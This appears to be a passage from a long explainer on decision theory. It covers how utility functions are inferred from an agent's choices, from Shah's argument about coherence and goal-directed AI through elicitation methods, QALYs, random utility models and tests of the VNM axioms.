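| San Francisco | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| San Jose | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Berkeley | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The round trip is worth 300 − 150 = 150. Staying in San Francisco is worth 100, and no other itinerary is worth more than 100 if every journey costs $50, so the agent's behaviour is now optimal. If the pattern of values repeats every three steps, the agent can go round for ever, paying each time, without violating any axiom.

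This function is more informative than the one for the twitching arm, because a repeating pattern predicts the next journey. It may still be the wrong explanation. Ngo points out that the agent might prefer histories in which it travels in a circle, as a tourist on a sightseeing bus does. An observer can distinguish the two explanations by offering the loop in the opposite direction. According to the values in the table, the reverse loop puts the agent in the right city only at time 3 and is worth 100 − 150 = −50. The agent should therefore stay at home if the table is right, but it might go if it prefers travelling in a circle.

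### Shah's argument about goal-directed behaviour

Shah was responding to an argument about what very capable AI systems will be like. An agent that violates the axioms follows a strategy when another would do at least as well in every situation and better in at least one. A sufficiently capable agent would notice and correct this, or at least leave no violation that people could find. So we should expect such a system to behave as if it maximises expected utility. Bales also examines this conclusion in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*. Many people add that an expected utility maximiser pursues goals, and that the results could be catastrophic if those goals are even slightly wrong.

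Shah rejects the further step because every policy maximises the expected value of some utility function, including the policies of systems that are not goal-directed in the ordinary sense. His examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated table of actions. There is also no particular way to exploit these systems, since it is hard to find anything they would mind losing.

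Shah uses such agents to argue only that intelligence by itself does not imply goals. He answers the objection that they are too stupid to matter by saying that an agent could contain an excellent model of the world that has no influence on its actions. He agrees that nobody would build one, but that is a fact about the people who build AI systems and does not contradict his claim.

The argument that slightly wrong goals lead to catastrophe fails in the same way if utility functions can be arbitrary. If a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and wrongly assigns 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe, it is slightly wrong, but the worst result is a stubbed toe. The catastrophic cases involve errors about a broad concept that affects many choices, and functions built from such concepts are a small and unusual part of all possible utility functions.

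*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a reply published by the research group AI Impacts, accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour but looks at what coherence arguments do in practice. An agent with incoherent preferences has a reason to reform them, its designers have a reason to make it more coherent, and coherent rivals may outcompete it. These pressures are plausible, but they act only on an agent that already has preferences its own choices can frustrate. The group's overview, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, concedes that they may often be too weak to matter. The reply's reason to expect goal-directed systems comes from how systems arise and compete, not from the theorem.

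### What the axioms can still rule out

The all-policies construction uses far less evidence than the theorem requires. A preference relation covers every pair of lotteries, but an observer watching a system act sees only one history. Shah points out that if the world is deterministic and the observer sees only which history the agent brought about, the axioms about mixtures don't apply, which leaves only transitivity. Ranking the actual history above all others satisfies it.

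The axioms constrain an agent's choices once someone can pose lotteries, even if the outcomes are very detailed. The earlier agent's indifference at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff conflicts with its choice of M (an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam) over N (a 40% chance of Cardiff, otherwise Amsterdam). If we replaced "Bangkok" with a complete history of the universe that includes a holiday in Bangkok, the answers would still conflict, provided we meant the same history in both questions.

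The conflict disappears only if the outcomes in one question never turn up in another. Suppose the analyst makes the question part of the outcome, so that "Bangkok in question 1" and "Bangkok in question 2" have separate utilities. Then any record of choices fits, as long as the two lotteries in each question are different. Let the agent choose L, with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, over M, with probabilities q₁, …, qₙ. Give each outcome the utility pᵢ − qᵢ. Then

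EU(L) − EU(M) = (p₁ − q₁)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)²,

which is always positive. For the choice of M over N above, the method gives Amsterdam −0.1, Bangkok 0.5 and Cardiff −0.4. Bangkok now beats Cardiff, but only in this question, so the number is no help with any other.

Describing outcomes in fine detail is not a problem in itself, but the axioms constrain an agent only where the same outcome appears in several choices, and very detailed descriptions tend to prevent that. Such descriptions also create lotteries that nobody can offer. Completeness requires the agent to rank "Bangkok in question 1" against "Bangkok in question 2", but asking the agent to choose between them would be a third question, so neither outcome could be on offer.

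An obvious remedy is to fix a list of features in advance and treat histories that agree on them as the same outcome. If the list leaves out exact sequences of twitches, no utility function can reward one particular sequence, so the construction for the robot arm fails. The circular traveller becomes inconsistent again if the list contains only cities and money.

Restricting outcomes further, to snapshots of the world at a single time, would exclude some sensible goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read a book in every year for a thousand years. No snapshot is enough to establish whether this has happened, since records can vanish or be false. Shah suggested to him a musician who wants to play a whole piece, and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest. The features on the list should therefore be able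 to describe what happens over time. Ngo later lost confidence in his two formal definitions of preference, over states and over whole histories, though he still broadly agreed with his argument.

Even with a fixed list of outcomes, a constant utility function fits any behaviour, including that of the twitching arm and the bottle cap. An agent may take either of two options if they lead to the same outcome or it is indifferent between them, so an agent that is indifferent among all outcomes can do anything. An observer who records only which option the agent took therefore can't treat every choice as a strict preference.

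Shah's logical point still holds after the remedy, because the list is an assumption that the analyst adds and the theorem doesn't supply. But once the list is fixed, a utility function can fail to fit the agent's choices. Suppose we offer Bangkok against a gamble on Cardiff or Amsterdam at twenty different chances of Cardiff. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets of answers, and a table of twenty answers could fit any of them. Leaving ties aside, a utility function with Cardiff best and Amsterdam worst fits only the 21 sets in which the agent switches at most once, from Bangkok to the gamble, as the chance of Cardiff rises. An agent that answered at random would produce one of these about once in 50,000 attempts. If a real agent produces one, we have learned something about it, and we can use a single number to predict its choices at every other chance of Cardiff.

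Shah also argues that a system that explicitly represents and maximises a utility function must have a fairly simple one, and that simple functions are especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. An observer who finds that a simple utility function fits a system's behaviour can't infer that the system explicitly represents it, since the robot that follows an engineer's table may fit a simple function just as well.

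### Which differences may count

Philosophers met the same problem when asking which preferences are rational. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, recounts John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly. If we treat cowardly and non-cowardly staying at home as different outcomes, his preferences form a consistent ranking, from best to worst: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home with cowardice.

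That seems fair to Maurice. Filipović contrasts him with Herb, an investor who prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, though all he wants is a higher return. Herb can use the same defence by insisting that Fiat when the alternative is Renault and Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen are different outcomes. If that is allowed, no pattern of choices can violate transitivity.

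Broome's solution is to let analysts distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice can be such a difference, but the name of the rejected share can't. This rule conflicts with the moderate Humean view, as Broome discussed in *Can a Humean be Moderate?* (1993). On that view, named after David Hume, no preference is irrational by itself, and rationality only requires preferences to be consistent with each other. But under Broome's rule, analysts can't test for consistency without first knowing that certain preferences would be unreasonable by themselves.

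Filipović doubts that anyone can say which differences count. He changes the story so that Maurice, if he stayed at home, would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having refused to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome, we have to know whether Maurice may rationally care about it, which is what the rule was supposed to tell us. If feeling silly counts, it is hard to see why Herb's dislike of certain comparisons shouldn't. Filipović suggests giving up the finer descriptions and accepting that requirements such as transitivity hold in some domains and not others. Mamou (2018), in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, answers Broome differently. He argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem captures everything relevant to the agent, so a separate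 theory of representation must decide whether the description is legitimate.

Broome's rule has a further drawback for someone inferring a utility function, because an unfamiliar agent may care about things that no reasonable person would. A maze-running system that heads for red objects, for example, doesn't need a justification for its interest in red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an empirical alternative, which is to settle the content of preferences by balancing fit against simplicity across everything the agent prefers. On this approach, a difference between outcomes counts only if it helps explain other choices. If Maurice goes climbing because staying at home would be cowardly, then a doctor's note that excuses him from climbing should make him stay at home. Herb's labels have no such consequences, because they apply only to the three comparisons they were invented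 to explain.

### Whose probabilities the lotteries use

The analyst can get a lottery's probabilities wrong as well as its outcomes. The VNM theorem takes the probabilities as given, but in most real decisions the agent relies on its own beliefs about them, as the mountaineer does when judging the weather.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both beliefs and utilities from choices. He replaced lotteries with *acts*. An act assigns an outcome to each possible *state* of the world, such as rain or no rain, and the agent doesn't know which state is actual. If preferences over acts satisfy Savage's axioms, there are a unique probability function P and a utility function u, fixed up to a positive affine transformation, such that the agent ranks each act f by

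U(f) = P(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + …

The idea behind P is that people would rather have a good prize depend on a likely event than on an unlikely one. If you prefer winning a prize on heads to winning the same prize on tails, you presumably think heads is more likely.

This inference requires the prize to be worth the same in either state, so the description of outcomes matters here too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better in hot weather, so "I drink lemonade" is too coarse and the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that yields "I drink lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. Describing outcomes more finely creates more of these impossible acts.

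Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a simpler route in 1963 by keeping some lotteries with known probabilities. In their framework, an act assigns a *lottery* to each state. They called the uncertainty about states a horse lottery, because the true odds in a race aren't given, and the lotteries with known probabilities roulette lotteries. Mixing two acts means mixing their lotteries state by state. The VNM axioms then give a unique P and a VNM utility, provided that improving an act's result in every state doesn't make the act worse and that the agent isn't indifferent between all acts.

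Their method also suggests a direct way to measure a belief. An experimenter offers the agent a choice between a prize if it rains and the same prize with probability p from a roulette wheel the agent trusts, then varies p until the agent is indifferent. If the agent is indifferent at p = 0.3, its probability of rain is 0.3, provided it values the prize equally in wet and dry weather.

An observer who skips this step can mistake a belief for a utility. We inferred u(late) = 0.8 because the delivery robot was indifferent between arriving late and a gamble with a stated 0.8 chance of arriving on time and a 0.2 chance of being destroyed. But suppose the robot thinks crashes are only half as likely as stated, and that it would otherwise arrive on time. Then a stated 20% risk of destruction is a 10% risk to the robot, and its utility for arriving late is 0.9. Similarly, if it is indifferent between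 returning to the depot and a stated 0.5 chance of arriving on time, its utility for returning is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

| Outcome | Utility if the robot believes the stated risks | Utility if it halves them |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 1 | 1 |
| Late | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Returned to depot | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Destroyed | 0 | 0 |

More questions of the same kind will not expose the mistake. To this robot, "destroyed" in a question means an even chance of being destroyed or arriving on time, which has a utility of 0.5. If we replace the 0 in the last column with 0.5 and rescale the column to run from 0 to 1, we get exactly the middle column. The wrong utilities therefore predict every answer about stated lotteries, and the robot passes every test of the axioms.

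The utilities in the middle column give the wrong prediction when the robot faces a risk it believes in. Suppose its own sensors show a road with a 15% chance of a fatal crash and otherwise an arrival on time. These utilities imply that the robot will take the road, since 0.85 is greater than the 0.8 they assign to arriving late. The robot actually values arriving late at 0.9, so it chooses to be late, and we have overestimated its willingness to risk destruction.

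A bet could reveal the discrepancy, but we can't offer the robot a prize for its own destruction, because a destroyed robot can't use a prize. Instead, we could tell it that another robot on the same road has a 20% risk of crashing, and offer it a prize if that robot crashes. If it is indifferent between this bet and a 10% chance it trusts of winning the same prize, it is halving the stated risk. This test requires some assumption that prizes keep their value from state to state. Without one, choices can't separate a state's probability from the utilities in that state, because they enter expected utility only as a product. A 20% chance of a given loss has the same effect as a 10% chance of a loss twice as large.

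### Choosing the list

The analyst should write the list of outcomes before looking at the choices the list has to explain. Some further rules follow from the cases above:

- Use each outcome in several questions, against different alternatives, so that the answers are able to conflict.
- Include a feature if changing it alone changes what the agent chooses. Colour belongs on the list for an agent that treats a red door and a blue door differently.
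- Leave out the date, the question and the agent's own action unless choices elsewhere show that the agent responds to them.
- State everything about an outcome that the agent would otherwise have to guess. An agent that hears only "the parcel arrives late" may assume an hour's delay in one question and a week's in another.
- Say where the probabilities come from, and check with a bet that the agent believes them.

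If the list turns out to be too coarse, the analyst can revise it, but should then test the new version on fresh questions.

A list of outcomes can be too fine or too coarse. If it is too fine, the number of outcomes grows about as fast as the number of recorded choices, the analyst has to add a distinction for each surprising answer, and the fitted function explains old answers much better than it predicts new ones. If it is too coarse, violations of the axioms tend to cluster around one outcome, or an outcome's utility shifts with some background fact such as the weather. But if the utility changes when the same gamble comes from a different source, the agent probably trusts one source more than the other, and the analyst should measure its beliefs before changing the list.

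## Asking the questions and fitting utilities to noisy answers

After listing the outcomes, the analyst has to find the points at which the agent is indifferent. In the proof of the theorem, the agent chooses between an outcome and the gamble G(p) for every p. In practice, the analyst can ask only a limited number of questions, and the agent may answer the same question differently the next time. Different procedures for choosing the questions also often lead to different utilities for the same person.

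### Four ways to find an indifference point

The *standard gamble* follows the proof most closely. The analyst offers a sure outcome against G(p), the gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and varies p until the agent is indifferent, which gives the outcome's utility. A quick way to search is bisection, in which each question halves the range that remains. Suppose the analyst wants the delivery robot's utility for arriving late (B), which is in fact 0.8:

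1. At a 0.5 chance of arriving on time, otherwise destruction, the robot takes B. Its utility for B is above 0.5.
2. At 0.75 it takes B again, so the utility is above 0.75.
3. At 0.875 it takes the gamble, so the utility is below 0.875.
4. At 0.8125 it takes the gamble again, so the utility is between 0.75 and 0.8125.

Seven questions narrow the range for one outcome's utility to less than 0.01. The robot has only two outcomes between its best and its worst, so 14 questions are enough to find all its utilities to this precision.

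However, one wrong answer can ruin the search. If the robot takes the gamble by mistake in the first question and answers the others correctly, the analyst concludes that the utility is between 0.4375 and 0.5. The analyst can't detect the mistake from the answers, because in bisection they never ask a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one. Asking one or two of the early questions again at the end is an easy safeguard.

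In the *certainty equivalent* method, the analyst keeps the gamble fixed and varies the sure outcome. This requires outcomes that come in fine steps, such as sums of money or minutes of delay. Suppose the robot can be anything from 0 to 60 minutes late, and the analyst gives these extremes utilities of 1 and 0. If the robot is indifferent between a certain delay of 40 minutes and an even chance of 0 or 60, then 40 minutes has a utility of 0.5. The analyst then finds the sure delay that matches an even chance of 0 or 40, which has a utility of 0.75, and the one that matches an even chance of 40 or 60, which has a utility of 0.25. If these are 24 and 52 minutes, the robot should also be indifferent between 40 minutes for certain and an even chance of 24 or 52, which the analyst can check.

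Because answers are reused, a mistake about the first midpoint shifts the other two. People are also tempted to work out the gamble's average payout instead of thinking about what they prefer. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) reports that 20 of 81 people did this.

A *multiple price list* puts all the questions on one page. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave people ten choices between a safe lottery that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. Both lotteries had a 1/10 chance of the higher prize in the first row, and this chance rose by 1/10 with each row. Someone who cares only about the average payout takes the safe lottery in the first four rows and the risky one after that. About two-thirds of people made more than four safe choices.

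The row where a person switches gives only a range and involves four sums of money. To get a utility function from it, the analyst has to assume a curve with one unknown. For example, if u(x) = x^(1 − r), someone who switches after six safe choices has an r between 0.41 and 0.68. A list for the robot could avoid this assumption by offering B against G(0.05), G(0.15) and so on up to G(0.95). A switch between 0.75 and 0.85 would then put the utility of B in that range.

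Ten bisection questions would give a much narrower range, but a list can reveal inconsistent answers. In the first list, 28 of Holt and Laury's 212 subjects went back to the safe lottery after switching to the risky one. Unclear instructions may explain much of this. Bruner (2008) cut the share of people who switched more than once from 13.3% to 2.3% in one format, and from 25.8% to 6.7% in another, by stressing that the payment rule rewarded honest answers. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2006) found in *Elicitation using multiple price list formats* that the layout can also influence answers, but concluded that a suitable design can control for such framing effects.

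People can also choose differently when the prizes are real. When Holt and Laury multiplied the payoffs by 20 but kept them hypothetical, 40% of people made six or more safe choices, the same share as with the original small prizes. When they paid the larger sums in cash, 62% did. Answers about hypothetical stakes may therefore poorly predict what an agent does when the stakes are real.

Wakker and Deneffe designed a fourth procedure, the *trade-off method*, for agents who misjudge the probabilities or don't know them. In one experiment, people imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and choosing between two operations. With the first disease, they would live five more years after the common operation and two after the new one. With the second, they would live six more years after the common operation and Y after the new one. Each person named the Y that would make them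 indifferent between the operations, and the average answer was 11.3 years. The experimenters then replaced the six years with the person's own answer and asked again. The next three averages were 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years.

Let p be the probability of the second disease and x₁ the first answer. Indifference means that

p·u(x₁) + (1 − p)·u(2) = p·u(6) + (1 − p)·u(5),

which rearranges to

p[u(x₁) − u(6)] = (1 − p)[u(5) − u(2)].

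The second question gives the same equation with u(x₂) − u(x₁) in the brackets on the left. The right-hand side is unchanged, so the steps from 6 to x₁ and from x₁ to x₂ are equal in utility, whatever p is. If 6 years has a utility of 0 and x₄ a utility of 1, then x₁, x₂ and x₃ have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The method would give the right utilities for delays even if a robot treated every stated risk as half as large, provided the stated probability stays the same throughout.

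The drawback of this method is that it needs one more indifference point and a longer chain of answers. If the errors are independent and equally large, the ninth value in the sequence has three times the error of the first. Blavatskyy (2006) showed in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions* that the middle values are the least certain once the analyst fixes the utilities at both ends. The analyst also can't choose where the sequence ends. Wakker and Deneffe had to drop four people because no lifespan would have made them indifferent in the last question.

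The table compares how many choices it takes to measure three utilities between the best and the worst, assuming four choices for each indifference point and ten rows in each price list.

| Method | What the analyst varies | Choices | Utilities that one wrong indifference point affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | Probability of the best outcome | 12 | That outcome's |
| Certainty equivalent, by midpoints | The sure outcome | 12 | That outcome's and those of later midpoints |
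| Price list | Probability, row by row | 30 | That outcome's |
| Trade-off | One outcome of a gamble | 16 | Potentially all three |

All four methods should give the same utilities for an agent that satisfies the axioms. To test this in people, Wakker and Deneffe took each person's x₁, x₂ and x₃ and offered them as sure outcomes in standard gambles between x₄ and six years. The indifference probabilities should have been 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Among the 20 people who answered these questions, the averages were 0.535, 0.698 and 0.875. Certainty equivalents also suggested more caution than the trade-off method, but less than the standard gamble. *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* likewise reports that certainty equivalents generally make people look more willing to take risks than standard gambles do.

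Wakker and Deneffe suggest two reasons. The first is that people overvalue a sure thing, and both the standard gamble and the certainty equivalent include one. The second is that people pay most attention to the quantity they are adjusting, which in a standard gamble is the probability, so they think harder about the risk. An analyst should therefore say which procedure produced a set of utilities. The robot's original four outcomes leave little choice of procedure. The certainty equivalent and trade-off methods need outcomes between "late" and "returned to depot", and there are none, whereas the standard gamble needs only a fine range of probabilities.

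### Quality-adjusted life years

The most established practical use of these methods is in health economics. A *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a weight for the person's state of health, where full health has a weight of 1 and being dead has a weight of 0. Five years at a weight of 0.6 count as three QALYs. Public bodies compare treatments by their cost per QALY gained, so they need a weight for every state of health that a treatment might prevent or cause.

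In the standard gamble, a person chooses between living in the impaired state for a fixed number of years and taking a gamble that gives either the same number of years in full health or immediate death. The chance of full health at which they are indifferent is the weight given to the impaired state. YHEC's *Standard gamble* (2016), a guide by a health economics consultancy in York, notes that many regard this as the most appropriate method when decisions involve risk, because it follows the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

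The weights in official use often come from a different question, the *time trade-off*. If someone considers ten years in a wheelchair as good as eight years in perfect health, the wheelchair gets a weight of 8/10 = 0.8. According to *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, researchers use this method to value the states of the EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire recommended in the UK and the Netherlands. States that people consider worse than being dead get negative weights. The question involves no lottery, so the answer is a VNM utility only under a further assumption, usually that each extra year of life is worth as much as the one before.

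Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias*, used both methods on the same 97 students in Rotterdam, with four bisection choices for each weight. The average weight for the worst of three health states was 0.518 by the standard gamble and 0.390 by the time trade-off. Suppose a treatment costs £100,000 and gives someone 20 years of full health instead of 20 years in this state. It gains 9.6 QALYs at about £10,400 each using the standard gamble weight, or 12.2 QALYs at about £8,200 each using the time trade-off weight.

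Lipman and colleagues then measured how each student weighted probabilities, how strongly they disliked losses, and how they valued extra years of life. Dislike of losses affects answers to both questions, because a person who thinks of the impaired life as already theirs is reluctant to give up years of it or to gamble with it. Correcting for all three factors lowered the two weights to 0.319 and 0.279, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. This agreement does not show that the corrected weights are accurate. For the mildest state, they were about 0.5, while the official Dutch value was 0.876. Lipman and colleagues attribute part of this gap to their sample of young, healthy students, and call for more work on the method before anyone relies on the corrected values.

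### Why answers vary

In the same experiment, 29 of the 97 students gave one health state a lower weight than another that was worse in at least one respect and better in none, and few of them can have meant to. Blavatskyy cites other experiments in which people often choose differently when they face the same pair of lotteries again, though less often when real money is at stake. Their attention may lapse, or they may have no precise preference between options that are close together. A language model may sample its answer at random from several possible answers, so its choices can vary even when the wording stays the same.

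A *random utility model* treats this variation as part of the choice. On each trial, every option has a utility equal to a fixed average plus some random noise, and the agent takes the option with the higher utility. The agent nearly always takes the better option when the two averages are far apart, and picks almost at random when they are close. The analyst estimates the averages and the amount of noise together from how often the agent chooses each option.

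### The logit form

In the *logit* form, the probability that the agent chooses lottery L over lottery M is

P(L over M) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[EU(L) − EU(M)])).

The positive number β measures how sensitive the agent is to differences in expected utility. If utilities are scaled from 0 to 1 and β = 10, the agent picks the better lottery 73% of the time when the expected utilities differ by 0.1 and 95% of the time when they differ by 0.3. As β grows, the choices approach those of an agent that never errs.

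Such a robot would answer the first bisection question above correctly 95% of the time, but the second only 62%, because 0.75 is so close to 0.8. It would get all four right in only about one attempt in five. Most of the errors are small, but fitting a model to many choices makes better use of the same answers, because no single answer can then rule out half of the range.

With a short list of outcomes, fitting is simple. Set the utility of destruction to 0. If L gives A, B and C with probabilities p and M gives them with probabilities q, then

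EU(L) − EU(M) = (p_A − q_A)u(A) + (p_B − q_B)u(B) + (p_C − q_C)u(C).

This is an ordinary logistic regression without a constant term. The predictors are the differences in probability, and the coefficients are the utilities multiplied by β. The fitted coefficients are the ones that make the recorded choices most probable. If they are 10 for A, 8 for B and 5 for C, setting u(A) = 1 gives β = 10, u(B) = 0.8 and u(C) = 0.5. The choices determine only the products of β and the utilities, so the analyst has to set the scale of the utilities before β has a meaning.

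The choice of which two outcomes fix the utility scale can affect numerical precision. In *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, the worst outcome was death. On a scale from 0 to 1, a very cautious person's utilities for all other outcomes might be so close to 1 that rounding could make different outcomes look equal. The researchers therefore set the utilities of the two worst outcomes to 0 and 1 during fitting, then rescaled all the utilities afterwards.

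If the outcomes are sums of money, the analyst usually fits a curve with a few parameters instead of a separate number for each sum. The fit can have several local optima, and a program that stops at the nearest one may miss the best. For this reason Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, used a Bayesian method. They drew a large sample of parameter values, weighting each by its prior probability and by how well it explained the choices. The spread of the sample also shows how uncertain each parameter is.

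### The Thurstone form

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed another random utility model in 1927. Each option x has a utility that varies from trial to trial along a normal curve with mean μx and standard deviation σx. If the noise in two options is independent, the difference between their utilities is also normal, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The agent chooses x when this difference is positive, so

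P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69 and Φ(1) ≈ 0.84.

Analysts often fit this model to choices between sure outcomes. They ask about many pairs, several times each, and record how often each option wins. If every option has the same noise σ, the gap between two means is √2·σ times the z-score that corresponds to the winning percentage. With more than two options, the pairs give more than one estimate of each gap. Analysts can average these estimates or, better, find the means that make the observed choices most probable.

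If the noise may differ between options, the analyst fixes one mean and one standard deviation to set the scale, and a program searches for the rest together. Four options give six pairs, and therefore six percentages, but also six free numbers to fit. Only with five or more options are there more percentages than free numbers. If one option in a pair always wins, the best-fitting gap between them is infinite. The usual remedies are to penalise large gaps or to include options in between.

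### Testing the fit on new choices

The more parameters a random utility model has, the more easily it can fit noise as if it were preference. The analyst should therefore set some choices aside before fitting and test how well the fitted utilities predict them. Wang and colleagues warn that many earlier studies interpreted utility curves without closely checking that the curves predicted behaviour. In their tests on six language models, the best-fitting curve predicted between 60% and 94% of held-out choices.

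Such a percentage is easy to misread because noise in the agent's choices limits how high it can go. If an agent picks its favourite of two options 69% of the time, nobody can predict more than 69% of its choices between them, even with perfect knowledge of its utilities. The analyst can estimate this ceiling by asking some questions more than once. At 69%, two answers to the same question agree about 57% of the time. Scoring the predicted probabilities is also more informative than counting correct guesses, since a model that predicts 69% should score better than one that predicts 99%, even though both guess the same option.

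The analyst should hold out whole questions, with all their repetitions. Otherwise a model could do well by reproducing the agent's earlier answers to the same question. Holding out questions of a different kind is a harder test. For instance, utilities fitted to gambles between the best and worst outcomes should also predict choices between lotteries over the outcomes in the middle.

### Two sources of distance

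Random utility models and the theorem both give numbers with meaningful distances between them, but the distances come from different evidence. In the theorem, they come from trade-offs between probabilities. B is closer to A than to C because the robot will trade B for a lottery over A and C only when the chance of A is above 60%. In a random utility model fitted to sure outcomes, the distances come from how often choices flip. B is close to A if the robot often picks B when offered both.

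Suppose the delivery robot's choices are noisy, with equal noise for every outcome. It picks A over B 69% of the time and B over C 84% of the time. These percentages correspond to z-values of 0.5 and 1, so the utility gaps from A to B and from B to C have a ratio of 1 to 2. The lotteries gave gaps of 0.2 and 0.3, a ratio of 2 to 3. The logit form gives a ratio of 1 to 2.07 for the same percentages, so the shape of the noise does not explain the difference.

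| | Gap from A to B | Gap from B to C | Chance of A, otherwise C, that equals B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From lotteries | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| From flips, with equal noise | 1 | 2 | 67% |

More choices between sure outcomes may not resolve the conflict. With equal noise, the robot should pick A over C with probability Φ(1.5), or 93%. Observing 93% would fit the ratio of 1 to 2, but it would also fit the lottery utilities with unequal noise. With utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and standard deviations of about 0.30 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.14 for C, the model also gives 69%, 84% and 93%. The flips show only how large each gap is compared with the noise, so the analyst had to assume something about the noise to turn them into distances.

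Lotteries avoid this problem. In the Thurstone formula, the agent chooses each option half of the time exactly when their means are equal, whatever the two standard deviations are. An analyst can therefore find the indifference point by varying a lottery's probability until the choices split evenly, without knowing how noisy the options are. The noise only determines how many repetitions this takes. If an agent has no noise, its choices between sure outcomes never flip and so give no distances, but lotteries still work.

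Wakker and Deneffe make a similar objection to asking people to rate outcomes from 0 to 100. Even if a person maximises expected utility, the ratings could be any increasing function of the right utilities. The same objection applies to a scale based on flips until someone tests it on lotteries.

To test this on the robot, the analyst offers B for certain against a lottery between A and C, and varies the chance of A. The choices should split evenly at a 67% chance of A if the flips measure VNM utility, and at 60% if the earlier lottery answers are right. The analyst also needs enough repetitions to be sure that the two scales differ. With 100 trials for each pair of sure outcomes, the estimated ratio of 2 between the gaps has a standard error of about 0.6, so its difference from the lottery ratio of 1.5 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 trials, the standard error is about 0.2. If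 the scale from the flips still fails, its ranking may be right, but the analyst should take the distances from the lottery answers.

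## Testing the axioms, and what to fit when they fail

A regression will return utilities for the delivery robot whether or not the robot's preferences satisfy the four axioms. Poor predictions on held-out choices suggest a problem but don't show which axiom has failed, and the right replacement model depends on which one it is. The analyst therefore needs separate questions to test each axiom.

### A test for each axiom

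An agent that can't rank two options will still pick one if it has to, so ordinary choice data hide failures of *completeness*. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes this criticism of the preference data used to align AI systems, because the people supplying it generally have to name a winner in every pair.

An indifferent agent also picks either option, so the analyst needs a way to tell indifference from a gap in the ranking. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, does this with small changes to one option. Suppose someone can't decide between a teaching job and a job as a musician. If they are indifferent, an extra $100 a year for teaching should make them choose it. If they still can't decide, although they would always take the teaching job with the raise over the same job without it, their ranking has a gap.

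Noisy choices can look like a gap in preferences, because a small raise may change them only a little. Trying several raises helps distinguish the two. In a random utility model, the share of choices for the teaching job rises steadily with the salary. With a gap in preferences, the share can stay flat over a wide range of salaries before it changes. The analyst can also allow "I can't compare these" as an answer.

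Completeness doesn't require an agent to have considered every pair of lotteries in advance. Gustafsson compares the agent to a calculator, which stores no list of sums but can work out any sum on request. Completeness fails only if the agent compares two lotteries and still has no ranking of them.

To test *transitivity*, the analyst asks about all three pairs in a triple of options and checks for a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Ten outcomes contain 120 triples, so it helps to know where cycles are likely. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when two cups taste the same. The drinker can tell one lump from three and prefers three, which completes the cycle. Good places to look are therefore series of options in which each differs only slightly from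 the next but the first and last differ noticeably.

A single cycle is weak evidence that an agent's preferences are intransitive, because random errors can also produce one. An agent that answers at random will produce a cycle in about a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. The noisy robot, which picks the better outcome 69%, 84% and 93% of the time in its three pairs, will produce a cycle about 9% of the time if its errors are independent.

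A better test is to repeat the questions and add up the shares of trials in which the agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. If its ranking varies between trials but is transitive within each trial, at most two of these preferences can hold at once, so the shares can't add up to more than 2, apart from sampling error. Checking only which option in each pair wins more than half of the time is less reliable, because an agent that ranks the options ABC, BCA and CAB on a third of trials each will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time, although it never has a cyclic preference.

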